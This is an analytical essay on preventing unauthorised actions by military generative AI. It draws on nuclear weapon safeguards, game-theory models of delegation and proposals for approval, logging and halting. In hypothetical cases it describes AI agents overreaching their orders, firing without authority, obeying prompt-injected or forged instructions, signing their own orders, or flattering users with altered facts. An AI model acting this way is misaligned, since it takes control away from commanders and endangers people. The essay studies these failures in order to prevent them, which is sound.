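# Safety measures against unauthorised actions by military generative AI, and whether rival great powers share an interest in them

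## What an unauthorised AI action is, and what a shared interest in preventing one means

An unauthorised action by a military AI system is one that nobody with the authority to do so has ordered or delegated. Armies have long dealt with the same problem in people, as when a sentry fires without leave or a captain sails past the line marked in his orders. It became a practical concern with machines once armed forces and intelligence agencies adopted generative AI, which can draft a plan and, if connected to the right systems, carry it out. Engineers and officers want to know how to prevent such actions. Diplomats face the further question of whether the United States, China and Russia, which compete in this technology, share an interest in preventing them and could do anything about it together.

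Generative AI means models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, that are trained on large bodies of data and produce text, code, images or plans on request. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) is a policy note for a commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023. It describes three possible uses for such models in weapons: interpreting sensor data, turning spoken commands into machine instructions, and adjusting a mission when circumstances change.

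By itself, a model of this kind only returns an answer. Once engineers connect it to tools, such as a mail system, a supply database or a drone's flight controls, it becomes an AI agent, which can carry out a series of actions. For example, a chatbot can write a resupply plan, but an agent with access to the logistics system can also place the orders.

Delegation is a commander's advance permission for a subordinate or a machine to act within stated limits, such as limits on place, time, type of target or amount of force. Commanders can delegate only authority they hold themselves. In decision support, by contrast, software recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) applies this distinction to the decision to go to war. A state could in effect delegate that decision to a machine through automated self-defence, such as an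 automatic response to a cyber attack, or its leaders could consult a machine and decide themselves.

### What American and Chinese forces use it for

The Pentagon's main channel for generative AI is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it had more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Grok and ChatGPT joined on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes the OpenAI product as cleared for unclassified work after months of security testing.

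Much of this is office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that staff use the portal to produce memos, slides and award packages, do research, and analyse files and drone footage. The figure of 100,000 agents should therefore be interpreted cautiously, because a "custom agent" on the portal may be little more than a chatbot with instructions and a folder of documents.

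Other uses are closer to operations. The head of the Pentagon's GenAI task force told an industry conference in November 2026 that an agent his team built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The figure is his own, reported in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. American forces also used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran, according to a Ukrainian report, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026). For targeting advice they have the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used neural networks to recognise targets in surveillance data (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025, *Code, Command, and Conflict*). Military targeting software is therefore older than the language models that developers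 now combine with it.

The evidence on China is mostly about what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has tried to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, including requests for decision support for commanders, targeting, cyber operations and intelligence analysis. One was for a system that would use large foundation models to process video, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Many of the others were for AI that is not generative. Budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting more than buying finished equipment.

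In later notices, the Chinese military named particular models. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI. It included a 10 July notice specifying DeepSeek for a cyber training range, with support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In January the military had sought servers able to run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

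Recorded Future (2025), a security firm, found a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed a military language model for intelligence work, trained on intercepted signals, satellite imagery, agents' reports and other intelligence. There is also at least one published trial of language models in command. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology ran a "digital chief of staff", built on language models, through a simulated amphibious landing and compared it with five experienced military specialists. The command team acted 43 per cent faster with the system, which is reportedly in use at battalion level, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian account of a South China Morning Post story. All such material calls for caution, because Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese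 papers, patents and procurement records and could not establish that all the products in them existed.

### Three kinds of unauthorised action

A system can act without authority in three ways, each with a different cause and calling for a different safeguard.

A military AI system can act without an order, doing something that is not part of any task it was given. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system on a border patrol that classifies a neighbour's warning shots as an attack and returns fire. If its commander had told it only to watch and report, nobody would have ordered the shooting, and it would have served no assigned purpose.

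In overreach, by contrast, the system has a legitimate order but exceeds its limits. Boulanin gives the example of a weapon that receives a spoken command. Its generative model has to turn a general instruction into an executable plan, and that plan may send the weapon into enemy territory the commander meant it to stay out of. The system may also adopt an intermediate goal that helps with the task but that the commander would have forbidden if asked.

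In a usurped command, the system faithfully follows an instruction from someone with no right to give it, such as a foreign intelligence officer or an insider of the wrong rank. In July 2026 members of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China played a war game about a crisis over Taiwan. In the last scenario, attackers tried to trick an AI system into following malicious instructions. The game also included interference with the logistics and routing systems that move American forces. An attack that combined the two could cause an AI agent to send a brigade's fuel to the wrong port because of a message that no American officer wrote.

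These cases are imagined, and it would take experiments and incident reports to establish how often real systems behave like this. The boundaries between the cases also depend on how the delegation is worded. Suppose the commander in the border patrol case had permitted the system to return hostile fire. The shots were a malfunction within the delegation if the permission covered whatever the system classified as hostile, but overreach if it covered only fire that really was hostile. Under a loosely worded delegation, the same events can therefore count as an authorised mistake rather than an unauthorised action, which gives a commander who wants to avoid or assign blame a reason to care about the wording.

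None of this covers bad advice. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned of models that alter the facts to match their users' biases. A general who approves a strike because of such an assessment has still approved it, so a lock that checks whether the right person gave the order would let the strike through. Erskine and Miller worry about this tendency to accept what a computer tells us, which psychologists call automation bias.

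An autonomous weapon that does what its commander intended is acting with authority. The American definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues quote from US submissions to the United Nations, covers systems that pick and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that seeks out radars, fits this definition. Russia's Lancet, which can find a target and crash into it, reportedly does too. When a commander launches a Harpy at an air-defence zone, the drone is autonomous because it selects the particular radar that it hits, but the attack is authorised because the commander permitted attacks on radars in that place. Many people object to autonomous weapons on legal or moral grounds even when they work as intended, and better control over unauthorised actions does not address those objections. A system with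 no weapon can also commit a serious unauthorised action if it sends a forged or mistaken order to people who have weapons.

### Why open-ended outputs are hard to bound

An engineer can write down in advance what triggers the Harpy and what the weapon then does. Older military automation mostly worked this way, with fixed rules that linked a limited set of inputs to a limited set of actions. Its failures could be terrible, but testers knew what to look for.

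A language model writes by choosing one word fragment after another, with probabilities that depend on all the preceding text. With a stock of 50,000 fragments, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible passages of 100 fragments, roughly a paragraph. Nearly all of these are gibberish that no model would produce, but the rest are still far too many to inspect. They include plans, computer code and orders to other units, which the model outputs through the same channel as harmless prose. Erskine and Miller stress that the model produces a likely continuation without looking anything up to check it, so the result may be false. The same request can also produce different answers at different times.

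When an AI agent carries out a long task, small risks of departing from orders accumulate if nobody checks the work between the first step and the last. Suppose that each step has a 99 per cent chance of staying within orders, independently of the others. A fifty-step task then has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of staying within orders throughout. This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and error rates vary a great deal between systems.

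Testing helps less than it does with older equipment. Boulanin points out that trials cannot cover every situation a deployed system will meet, and that developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that performance can drop sharply outside familiar conditions. For example, a targeting system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, and its operators may not notice. Boulanin thinks governments already had these problems with machine learning in weapons, and that generative AI mostly makes them worse. He wrote in April 2025, several generations of models ago. Greater reliability since then would lower the error rate at each step, but it would not reduce the number of things an agent can do, which grows with every tool its users connect.

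### Three meanings of a shared interest

Officials often say that nobody wants a machine to start a war. That is very likely true, but it doesn't settle what any government will do to prevent one. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, illustrates the difference between not wanting such a war and acting to prevent it.

Suppose two rival states must each set a rule for some class of military action, such as shooting down incoming drones or responding to a cyber intrusion. Each state can require human approval of every action (R) or delegate the decision to the machine (D). Delegation is not itself an unauthorised action, since the commander has permitted it, but it removes the person who might have caught one. A state that delegates therefore accepts a greater risk of unauthorised actions in return for speed. Requiring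 approval lowers that risk but does not eliminate it, because an agent may act before anyone approves, and a tired officer may approve whatever the agent proposes.

Both rules have supporters inside the Chinese military. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found that the PLA's newspaper keeps publishing pieces affirming that the human commander makes the final decision. The number of such pieces rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to the summary in УНІАН's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*. In August 2026, however, Сизов reported that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, director of the PLA's Army Engineering University, had argued in a leading military journal that AI should automate decisions in real time.

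In the tables below a higher number is a better result. Each cell gives the state's own payoff first and its rival's second.

Suppose first that delegation is simply a bad bargain, because the accidents cost more than the speed is worth:

| Harmony | Rival requires approval (R) | Rival delegates (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Own side requires approval (R) | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Own side delegates (D) | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

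If the rival requires approval, a state gets 3 by doing the same and 1 by delegating. If the rival delegates, the state gets 2 by requiring approval and 0 by delegating. Requiring approval is better by two points in either case, so each government will do it out of self-interest and no agreement is needed. The two sides might still exchange technical advice, since each is better off when the other's machines are under control, but neither would wait for the other to go first.

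The picture changes if speed matters chiefly against an opponent who also has it. A human who takes thirty seconds to approve a shot may be quite good enough against another human, and hopeless against a machine. Game theorists call the result an assurance game, or stag hunt:

| Assurance | Rival requires approval (R) | Rival delegates (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Own side requires approval (R) | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
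| Own side delegates (D) | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival chooses restraint (3 against 2) or delegation (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are therefore both stable, and mistrust can lead two governments to delegate even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Let p be a state's estimate of the probability that its rival requires approval. Restraint then yields 3p on average, and delegation yields 2p + (1 − p), which is p + 1. Restraint is the better choice when p is greater than one half. If being the only restrained side were a catastrophe, worth −3 instead of 0, the order of preference would be the same but p would have to exceed four fifths. Both sides therefore need reassurance, meaning evidence that makes each confident enough about the other. A promise can be enough if the other side believes it, because neither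 side gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

In the last case delegation confers an advantage whatever the rival does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival requires approval (R) | Rival delegates (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Own side requires approval (R) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Own side delegates (D) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 points by delegating and 2 by holding back. If its rival delegates, it gets 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back. Both states therefore delegate and get 1 each, although both would get 2 if they held back. Reassurance does not change this, because a state gains one point by delegating however sure it is of its rival's restraint. Only enforceable limits can sustain the better outcome. A penalty for delegating works if the average loss from it is more than one point, so a penalty of 4 requires a better than one-in-four chance of detection. There is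 no world authority to impose the penalty, so it usually has to come from the rival. If each state answers cheating by delegating from then on, restraint can last as long as both value the next period at least half as much as the present one and each can find out what the other has done. This is hard to establish when the limits are on software, because a drone that waited for approval may look identical from outside to one that did not.

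In all three tables, each state is better off when its rival requires human approval, and both prefer mutual restraint to mutual delegation. A joint declaration that people should stay in control of military AI is therefore compatible with all three, and an observer can infer very little from it about whether the signatories will comply. An observer would learn more from seeing a state keep human approval while believing its rival had dropped it, or drop it while confident of its rival's restraint.

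Two states may face different payoffs. If one has the payoffs in the harmony table and the other has those in the prisoner's dilemma, the first requires approval and the second delegates, and they receive 2 and 3 respectively. Mutual restraint would lower the second state's payoff from 3 to 2, so it has no reason to sign an agreement unless it gets something else in return. Such differences are plausible. According to Probasco and colleagues, for example, the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, and an army with little faith in its officers may value their approval less. Payoffs may also vary by task within one state, which could face the harmony payoffs for the release of nuclear weapons and the prisoner's dilemma for defence against drone swarms. Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, and new evidence about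 accidents or speed could change those beliefs.

There are three competing views on what the United States, China and Russia can do about unauthorised AI actions. The first is that the rivals share an interest in preventing these actions and can act on it, the second is that their rivalry leaves little room for agreement, and the third is that a treaty should require human control. The disagreement is partly about which table is accurate.

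## Measures that tie a machine's action to a human order

Whichever of these tables is accurate, a government that wants to prevent unauthorised actions needs working safeguards before it has much to discuss with a rival. The most developed safeguards protect nuclear weapons, whose designers have worked on the problem since the 1950s.

### The always/never rule

American officials want a nuclear weapon to detonate on its target whenever the president orders it, and never otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook. The two halves of the rule conflict because each safeguard against unauthorised detonation, such as a code, a second officer or a sensor, can also fail when the order is genuine.

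Governments differ in how they balance what the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) calls positive control, the ability to use the weapons when leaders want to, and negative control, the ability to prevent their use otherwise. Leaders can keep the means of launching in their own hands or give them to commanders in the field. Some states may move from the tighter arrangement to the looser one as a crisis worsens, because they need to be able to use their weapons even under attack. The rules a force follows in peacetime are therefore weak evidence of what it will do in a war.

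Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third requirement, that elected civilians should control nuclear weapons much more closely than other arms. This requirement can make the original conflict worse. A rule that only the president may order a launch protects civilian control, but it leaves the force unable to launch if an attack kills the president first.

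The Department of Defense has numerical limits for the "never" half. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash. The military also measures the "always" half, as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. US Strategic Command defines this probability in an instruction examined in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

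### Codes, pairs of people and sensors

A permissive action link prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without a code, which higher authority holds and releases only with an order. A thief or a mutinous officer who has a bomb therefore can't set it off. Crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers also need a code from outside, which arrives with the president's order.

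The lock verifies only that someone has entered the right code. It cannot detect that the president was misinformed or that the sender stole the code, and it does not protect against accidents that damage the weapon.

The two-person rule prevents some unauthorised actions that the lock does not. Whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, at least two people must be present, both screened for reliability and both knowledgeable enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Knowledge matters as much as reliability, because someone who does not understand the task cannot check the person doing it. The rule also assumes that the two people are unlikely to go wrong together. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand cases will both fail once in a million if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing if whatever defeats one also defeats the other.

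Sensors check whether the weapon is on its way to a target. A missile warhead will not arm unless its instruments record the predictable sequence of acceleration and flight. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. Neither exploded, but an accidental fall is much like a deliberate release, and engineers learned that sensors were not enough by themselves. Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that designers therefore added a separate signal of human intent, a pattern of pulses so distinctive that a fire or a short circuit is very unlikely to reproduce it.

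Modern American nuclear weapons have two independent switches, one for the intent signal and one for the flight signal, that keep electricity away from the parts that cause a detonation. According to the handbook, the weapon cannot store the intent signal, so a person has to enter it. In a fire or crash, other components fail before the switches do, which disables the weapon. This protection works without power, a computer or a person noticing the problem.

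### The disputed row of zeros

Locks help only if the people who operate them keep them locked. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered more safeguards against unauthorised launches. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, claimed that the Air Force complied by installing a code on its Minuteman missiles but set it to 00000000, because it worried more about delaying a launch than about an unauthorised one.

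The Air Force denied that a code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military gave this answer when the House Armed Services Committee asked about the claim.

Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force manuals. The 1973 edition gave 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. He added that he and thousands of other crew members could confirm that the zeros stayed in place during the launch procedure. The Air Force fitted new panels in 1977, and the 1978 manual was the first to include an instruction to insert an unlock code.

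Blair was a campaigner with a case to make, and the code's normal setting may not have been the one used in war. His strongest evidence, which doesn't depend on the digits, is a quotation from a declassified official history that describes the 1977 change as "removing the launch enable code" from the launch control centre. If the quotation is accurate, the crew had the code in the room until then, so it could not have stopped them whatever the digits were. They still had to turn their launch keys, so the missiles had some safeguard.

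Blair says the lock became effective because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by having fewer launch officers. Those who remained would be on alert duty more often, so the Air Force decided to let them take turns sleeping during a shift. That broke the two-person rule, so the command needed a lock that could stop the officer who was awake from acting alone. Blair says crews had already slept on duty for years while their superiors ignored it.

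This single, disputed case suggests that whoever inspects an AI system should find out where the codes are and whether crews follow the checklist, because an official can truthfully report that a lock exists when it has no effect. It does not show that soldiers usually defeat their safeguards. The Air Force now emphasises the Minuteman system's redundancy, and a missile officer told Air Force Global Strike Command that the system has no single point of failure.

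### Authenticated orders and limited permissions

The closest equivalent of a launch code for an AI agent is an authenticated order. The commander's device attaches a digital signature, which is a number computed from the text of the order and a secret key. The receiving software can check that the signature came from that key and that nobody has altered the text. If the order also includes a serial number, the software can reject a copy that an enemy recorded and sent again later.

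Such a check would stop the forged message in the earlier example, in which an agent sends a brigade's fuel to the wrong port. But the check has to be in the software that releases the fuel, and the agent must have no access to the commander's key. With the key, the agent could sign its own orders, which would put it in the same position as Blair's launch crew.

A signature does not help if its rightful owner misuses it or a thief steals the key. It also covers only the order, while an agent reads other material, such as e-mails, web pages and intelligence reports, which may contain instructions planted by an enemy. If this attack, called prompt injection, succeeds, the agent can do something other than what its valid order says. *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo by Solomon, includes prompt injection among the attacks that the military should test for before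 it deploys a model.

Engineers can reduce the damage an agent can do by limiting its tools and targets. An agent that drafts supply plans may need to read the stock database, but it does not need to place orders. A drone's flight controls can reject any destination outside a given area, whatever plan the model produces. These limits work against both overreach and planted instructions because they block the forbidden action whatever its cause.

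Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would vary the limits by function. They would give more freedom to systems that collect intelligence or classify sensor data, and require immediate human evaluation and approval for choosing and attacking targets. But a system with more freedom to handle data can influence what the people choosing targets see.

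A complete list of prohibitions is also hard to write. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects that enforcing what advanced agents must not do will be far harder than directing them to particular tasks. A list of permitted tools is easier to enforce than a list of forbidden results, but an agent can still cause a forbidden result with a permitted tool. For example, an agent that can only send e-mail can still send a false warning to an air-defence battery.

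Permissions can also expire. An order to block traffic from a foreign network might be sensible during an attack and harmful the next morning, when the same network is carrying diplomatic messages. If the permission ends before then, the agent needs a new decision from someone who knows what has changed. The US Air Force does something similar with its Minuteman launch codes, which it changes every year, according to a missile officer in a base press release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The work can take up to 20 hours at a site.

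Expiry limits how long a mistake or a stolen permission can last, but it does not prevent anything before the deadline. It may also fail to stop what the agent has already started. If the agent has scheduled a program to run at midnight or passed an instruction to another unit, either can take effect after the agent's own permission has ended. To prevent this, engineers would have to attach the deadline to every action that follows from the order.

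### Human approval of listed actions

The most familiar proposal is that a person must approve certain actions in advance. Solomon argues that a language model should not be able to initiate, approve or carry out by itself the use of force, the nomination or ranking of targets, changes to the rules of engagement, or operational plans in a crisis. A designated official would have to approve the model's output before anyone used it. In crisis-sensitive or strategic work, this official would be at least a lieutenant colonel or a civilian equivalent, and would record the request, the output and a short justification. Solomon thinks the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons does not fully cover models that only give advice.

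Approval can stop all three kinds of unauthorised action if the official can recognise one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes a case in which this would be very hard. Suppose an automated system collects and interprets all the data from satellites and radars, then gives a national leader a confident recommendation to launch. The leader makes the final decision, so the arrangement complies with a rule that humans must stay in control, but the leader has only the information the system supplied.

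In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and produced a false alarm. A realistic training tape contains the same data as a real attack would produce. Lin thinks an AI system that integrated the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, and that only someone able to look beyond those data could have realised the mistake.

Approval therefore needs a second source of information as well as a second decision-maker. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for either, because both copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Lin also considers an application less risky if people have enough time to review its output. He contrasts choosing targets before a conflict, when officers can examine each recommendation, with choosing them during one.

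### Lost communications, halting and records

A safe default determines what a system does when it loses contact with its commander. For a nuclear weapon, the safe default is to do nothing. Donnell describes a design philosophy in which the weapon must become unusable before its protective barriers fail, even in an unforeseen accident. An engineer could apply the same principle by having a reconnaissance drone return home, or a planning agent save its work and stop.

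Other systems have no harmless way to stop. If a ship's missile defence shuts down when the radio fails, the crew may die. If an agent defending a network stops, an intruder who is already inside can carry on. Stopping by default also gives the enemy a reason to jam communications, since jamming would then disable the machines. And if the enemy replaces the link with a convincing imitation, the system may never stop, because it would not detect a loss of contact.

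American presidents faced the same problem with nuclear weapons and at times chose the opposite default. President Eisenhower, in instructions based on an authorisation of May 1957, allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was no time for a presidential decision. According to Feaver and Geers, as many as seven senior commanders had some authority of this kind between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. This delegation meant an enemy could not disarm the United States by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines.

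Advance permission was incompatible with a lock whose code only the president's staff could release. A commander who might have to act alone needed everything required to give a valid order, and so could also give an invalid one that looked valid to subordinates. It was also unclear how authority would return to civilians if communications were restored during a fast-moving crisis. Feaver and Geers think the case for advance permission was much stronger for defensive weapons, which had to be used quickly to be effective and would have exploded mostly over American and Canadian territory. A similar distinction could apply to AI. An agent that has lost contact might keep permission to isolate its own side's computers but lose permission to act on anyone else's.

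A means of halting the system deals with errors that the earlier measures miss. Some American nuclear weapons have a disablement system that lets a person make the warhead inoperable without blowing it up. Annett and Giordano want military AI to have immediate cutoffs and warnings that reach a human supervisor early enough to be useful. Lin's other conditions for lower-risk use include that staff can carry on without the AI component, since otherwise they will hesitate to switch it off, and that the remedy does not depend on the failed system.

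Blair gives a crude example of an independent remedy. If a Minuteman seemed about to launch by mistake, a security team would drive out and park a truck on top of the silo, so that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. If this worked at all, it was because the truck did not depend on the missile's electronics. A stop button that sends the agent a request depends on the agent to comply. Cutting the agent's network connection or cancelling its passwords does not, though neither can undo an action that the agent has completed.

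Tamper-resistant logs record what the agent did and who authorised it. Each entry often includes a short number computed from the previous one, so anyone who alters an old record must also alter every later one. Solomon would require the military to timestamp every output, link it to a supervising person and keep it for at least five years. The person who approved a recommendation would be legally responsible for it.

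A log can discourage people from misusing an agent, and investigators can use it to find out whether an incident began with a forged order, a careless permission or a fault in the model. That can matter in a crisis if a government has to explain quickly that it did not intend an attack. But a log does not stop an action. A record of what a model received and produced may not show why the model produced that output, and officers will read only a small part of a log that grows by thousands of entries a day.

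### Testing and bans

Testing comes before these measures and is meant to keep a bad system out of service. Solomon proposes that testers attack each model before deployment, for example by trying to make it misuse its tools or reveal secret data. They would also run it through simulated crises, and the military would suspend any model that failed the tests for escalation.

Donnell argues that nobody can make a nuclear weapon safe by testing it, because destructive tests are expensive and no number of them could represent every possible accident. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, the nuclear standard for accidents, therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. Software trials are much cheaper than destroying warheads,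 so for AI the number of trials is less of an obstacle than the variety of situations to test, especially as an enemy will look for situations that the testers missed.

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) suggest using a method from civil nuclear power to combine evidence about several safeguards. Analysts start with a fault, such as an AI system reporting a missile that does not exist, and estimate the probability that each later safeguard will miss it. They can then compare the total risk with a limit. Saltini and Pan's example is to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million a year.

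Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces ten false reports a year. Automatic checks miss one in 100 of them, human operators miss one in 100 of the remainder, and leaders act on one in 1,000 of those that reach them. The expected number of accidental launches is 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in a million per year, which is ten times the proposed limit. If the reports that get past the automatic checks are unusually convincing to people, and operators miss half of them, the risk is 50 times greater with the same equipment. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that estimates for human behaviour and organisations are difficult to make, and that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with any confidence. They think governments would still learn from the attempt that a promise to keep humans involved is not enough.

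If testing cannot make a use acceptable, the remaining option is to ban it. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the GC REAIM commission, proposes red lines on AI involvement in nuclear decisions. A ban removes the need to predict how a model would behave in the forbidden role. Shanahan considers automated launch authority relatively easy to prohibit.

The harder cases fall just outside the prohibited role. Lin imagines an AI system permitted to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that help an enemy aim its conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders may see the attack as preparation for nuclear war. The system has no part in nuclear command, so a ban on AI in nuclear decisions would not cover it. A ban wide enough to cover it would also forbid some activities that armed forces regard as ordinary.

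### Why one act is easier to lock than many steps

Nuclear weapons are unusually well suited to locks. Designers know in advance that detonation is the event to control, and they can surround the critical parts with a barrier so that every route to detonation goes through a few switches. Crews almost never need to unlock a weapon for a real attack, so the procedure can be slow and awkward. The intent signal is reliable partly because nothing else the weapon is normally exposed to resembles it.

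An AI agent's work rarely has a single event of this kind. An agent that manages fuel for an army might correct an entry in a stock list, mark a depot's reserve as surplus, move six trucks to another route and cancel a delivery that now appears unnecessary. These are routine tasks for a supply clerk, and the agent has permission for each of them. But if the first correction was wrong, a brigade may run out of fuel two days later, without the agent ever having requested permission to immobilise it.

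Shanahan is concerned about errors that spread through connected systems, where a minor fault in one model can have a disproportionate effect once others rely on its output. A lock on each system would not necessarily help, because each may be working within its permissions. The harm comes from the combination of their actions, and no single component tracks all of them.

A lock on every step would be no better. An officer who has to approve hundreds of changes to stock lists will soon approve them out of habit, and such approvals are weak evidence of what the officer intended. A more practical design puts locks where an error would be hard to reverse. The agent could rearrange figures and draft instructions freely, but a person would have to approve cancelling a delivery or sending an order to trucks outside the base. An engineer could also limit the combined effect of many actions, for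 instance by blocking any series of changes that leaves a unit with less than three days' fuel, though someone would have to think of each harmful combined effect beforehand.

### How much a person can approve

Human approval also takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that agents defending a military network take 600 actions an hour, such as closing connections, isolating computers and changing passwords, and that an officer needs two minutes to review each one properly. Each hour of operation would then require 1,200 minutes of review, or 20 officers working without a break. Covering a full day in eight-hour shifts would take 60 officers, plus extra staff to cover illness and leave.

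Now suppose that only 2 per cent of the actions have effects outside the network, and that the force reviews only those. One officer can review the 12 such actions that occur each hour in 24 minutes.

| Actions reviewed | Number per hour | Review time per hour | Officers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 1,200 minutes | 20 |
| Only those that leave the network | 12 | 24 minutes | 1 |

The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the sorting misses one in 20 of the actions that leave the network, about 14 a day go out with no review. The agent should not sort its own actions, because the fault that caused a wrong action could also cause a wrong label. A fixed rule at the edge of the network that holds back any message with an outside address is more dependable, but it can still miss an internal change that has an external effect later, such as a new setting on a server that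 communicates with an ally.

Whether an action leaves the network is also an imperfect measure of its danger. Each hour 588 actions stay inside, and some could be serious, such as locking a commander out of the system during a battle. If one in 10,000 of them exceeds the agent's orders, about 1.4 unauthorised actions a day go unreviewed. The force could check a random 5 per cent, which would take a second officer about 59 minutes an hour. That would give a fair estimate of the error rate over time, but each bad action would still have a 95 per cent chance of escaping review.

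The workload can also rise well above the average. During a serious attack, 60 actions with outside effects might arrive in ten minutes. One officer would need two hours to review them, and the attack might be over by then. The force would have to keep more officers ready than it normally needs, let the actions wait, or allow the agents to proceed without approval when their mistakes could do the most harm.

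## The view that rivals share an interest and can act on it

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave this view its classic form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), when the United States and the Soviet Union were building missiles against each other. They argued that enemies who want to defeat each other can also both want to avoid a war that neither intends. The argument did not depend on the hostility ending. They used the term "arms control" for any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence or reduces the cost of preparing for it.

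Schelling and Halperin's idea of arms control is much broader than disarmament. They left open whether a good measure would reduce forces, increase some of them, or only change how a government deploys and controls them. A better lock on a warhead could count as arms control even if the number of warheads stayed the same. A measure also did not have to be a treaty, since each government could take a step that the other noticed and reciprocated.

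*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by former secretary of state Henry A. Kissinger and political scientist Graham Allison, applies this argument to AI. Even as the two superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons, they write, they found "islands of shared interests". Each government guarded its arsenal against rogue officers and terrorists for its own safety. But a rogue who seized one country's weapon could also threaten the other, so each government had a reason to explain to the other how it kept its weapons secure.

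Kissinger and Allison did not expect the United States or China to give up AI, because they thought no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They dismissed the 2023 calls for a pause or a ban for the same reason. They also thought AI would be harder to limit than missiles, because private firms develop it, rivals cannot count it, and it spreads too quickly for long negotiations. They therefore proposed a modest first step, in which the American and Chinese leaders would talk privately about what each feared and what each was doing at home, and scientists from both countries would advise them on what to discuss next.

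### Three premises

Applied to unauthorised actions, the argument has three premises: no government wants to lose command of its forces, one side's accident endangers the other, and preventing such accidents need not change the balance of power.

Hardly anyone disputes that governments want to command their own forces. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss-based diplomat, argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared instinct for self-preservation could make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails. But a government can dislike a risk and still accept some of it in return for something else, as Eisenhower did when he gave his commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Leaders who want to avoid unauthorised actions may therefore not be willing to give up much to prevent them.

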